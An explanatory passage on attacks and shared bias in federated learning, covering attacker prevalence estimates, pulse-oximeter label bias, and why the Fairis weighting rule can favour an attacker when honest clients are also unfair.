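Compromised clients did about twice as much damage as an equal number of fake ones, but fake clients were so much cheaper that an attacker could add more of them. At $1 each, 3,401 fake clients would cost $3,401 and outnumber the real ones. The prices are assumptions, and a service that checks each device or account would make fake clients harder to create.

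### How common are attackers?

In large systems, attackers seem very unlikely to control a majority of real devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, point out that Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations. Many papers assume that an attacker controls 25% of the clients, which here would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% practical for attackers who corrupt training data and 0.01% for attackers who manipulate the updates themselves, which would still mean a million and 100,000 phones, respectively.

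At these levels, corrupted data lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by between 0.1 and 2 percentage points on three datasets. Manipulated updates did more harm, lowering accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%. That is a large drop for one client in 10,000, although Shejwalkar and colleagues describe averaging as highly robust. With simple defences such as clipping, accuracy usually fell by less than a point even when 1% of clients were attackers.

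They consider attacks less of a concern among banks and hospitals, where contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software. In their tests of such small federations, corrupted data did not affect even plain averaging.

These estimates cover attackers who want to make a model less accurate. They give good reason to expect that most clients will be honest, but those clients can still be biased.

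### Bias that most clients share

A majority is reliable when its members make mistakes independently. Suppose each of 51 banks independently has a 30% chance of having prejudiced records. The probability that 26 or more have prejudiced records is then about 0.14%, and it falls further as more banks join. Now suppose all 51 learned to lend from the same manual, which had a 30% chance of being prejudiced. The chance of a biased majority is then 30%, and adding banks that used the same manual doesn't reduce it.

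Attackers who work alone introduce bias independently of one another, but historical discrimination and faulty measurement often bias many clients in the same way, because institutions in one country share laws, suppliers, training and customs.

Pulse oximeters are a well-documented example. Hospitals use these fingertip sensors to estimate how much oxygen is in a patient's blood, and the readings tend to be too high for patients with darker skin. Suppose a group of hospitals trains a model to identify patients who need oxygen, and nearly all of them label their records from the sensor readings. Those hospitals would miss some Black patients in need, and their updates would be similar. A hospital that tested blood samples instead would have better labels, but its update would be an outlier, and a filter working as intended would remove it.

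Group gaps in census records are also widespread, as Chang and Shokri's standalone models showed. The Adult data come from the census too, and *Fairis* found that its method gave no protection there against all but the strongest attack. With three clients, an equal share is 0.333. The attacker's share depended on how hard it tried to widen the gap between men and women:

| Strength of the attack | Attacker's weight on Adult | Accuracy gap from a normal client |
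|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.343 | 5.7 points |
| 0.5 | 0.335 | 18.3 points |
| 1 | 0.336 | 23.8 points |
| 2 | 0.183 | 20.1 points |

Rewriting the Fairis formula shows why. With $m$ clients and an average reported score of $\bar E$, client $k$'s weight is

$$a_k=\frac1m+\frac{\bar E-E_k}{m\eta-\sum_jE_j}$$

A client therefore gets more than an equal share whenever its score is lower than average. Suppose an attacker reports an EOD of 0.50 and $\eta=1.01$. If the two honest clients report 0.05 and 0.10, the attacker's weight is 0.21. If they report 0.55 and 0.60, its weight is 0.37, the largest of the three. Moderate attackers on Adult benefited in the same way from the honest clients' unfairness. Only the strongest attack stood out, and a server with test data could have detected it from its poor accuracy.

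According to *Fairis*, a rule that judges each client by its own score is hard to manipulate but fails when all clients are unfair, while a rule that compares clients with the population, as FairFed does, can adapt but lets an attacker imitate the population. The paper leaves open how to design a rule that avoids both weaknesses.

Such a rule could still help only if some clients were fair. If five banks send coefficients on sex between 0.7 and 0.9, every weighted average of them also falls in that range. The same limit applies to FairFed, Fairis and any other method that only chooses non-negative weights that add up to one, even if the server has trusted data. To get below 0.7, the server has to add a correction of its own or the clients have to train differently.

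Local debiasing can correct this bias when the clients' records contain accurate information that training has used badly. When all the clients in Chang and Shokri's study reweighted their records, the gap between the sexes in income predictions fell sharply. Reweighting would not repair the hospitals' model, because their records don't show which patients had low oxygen that the sensor missed. The hospitals would need new measurements.
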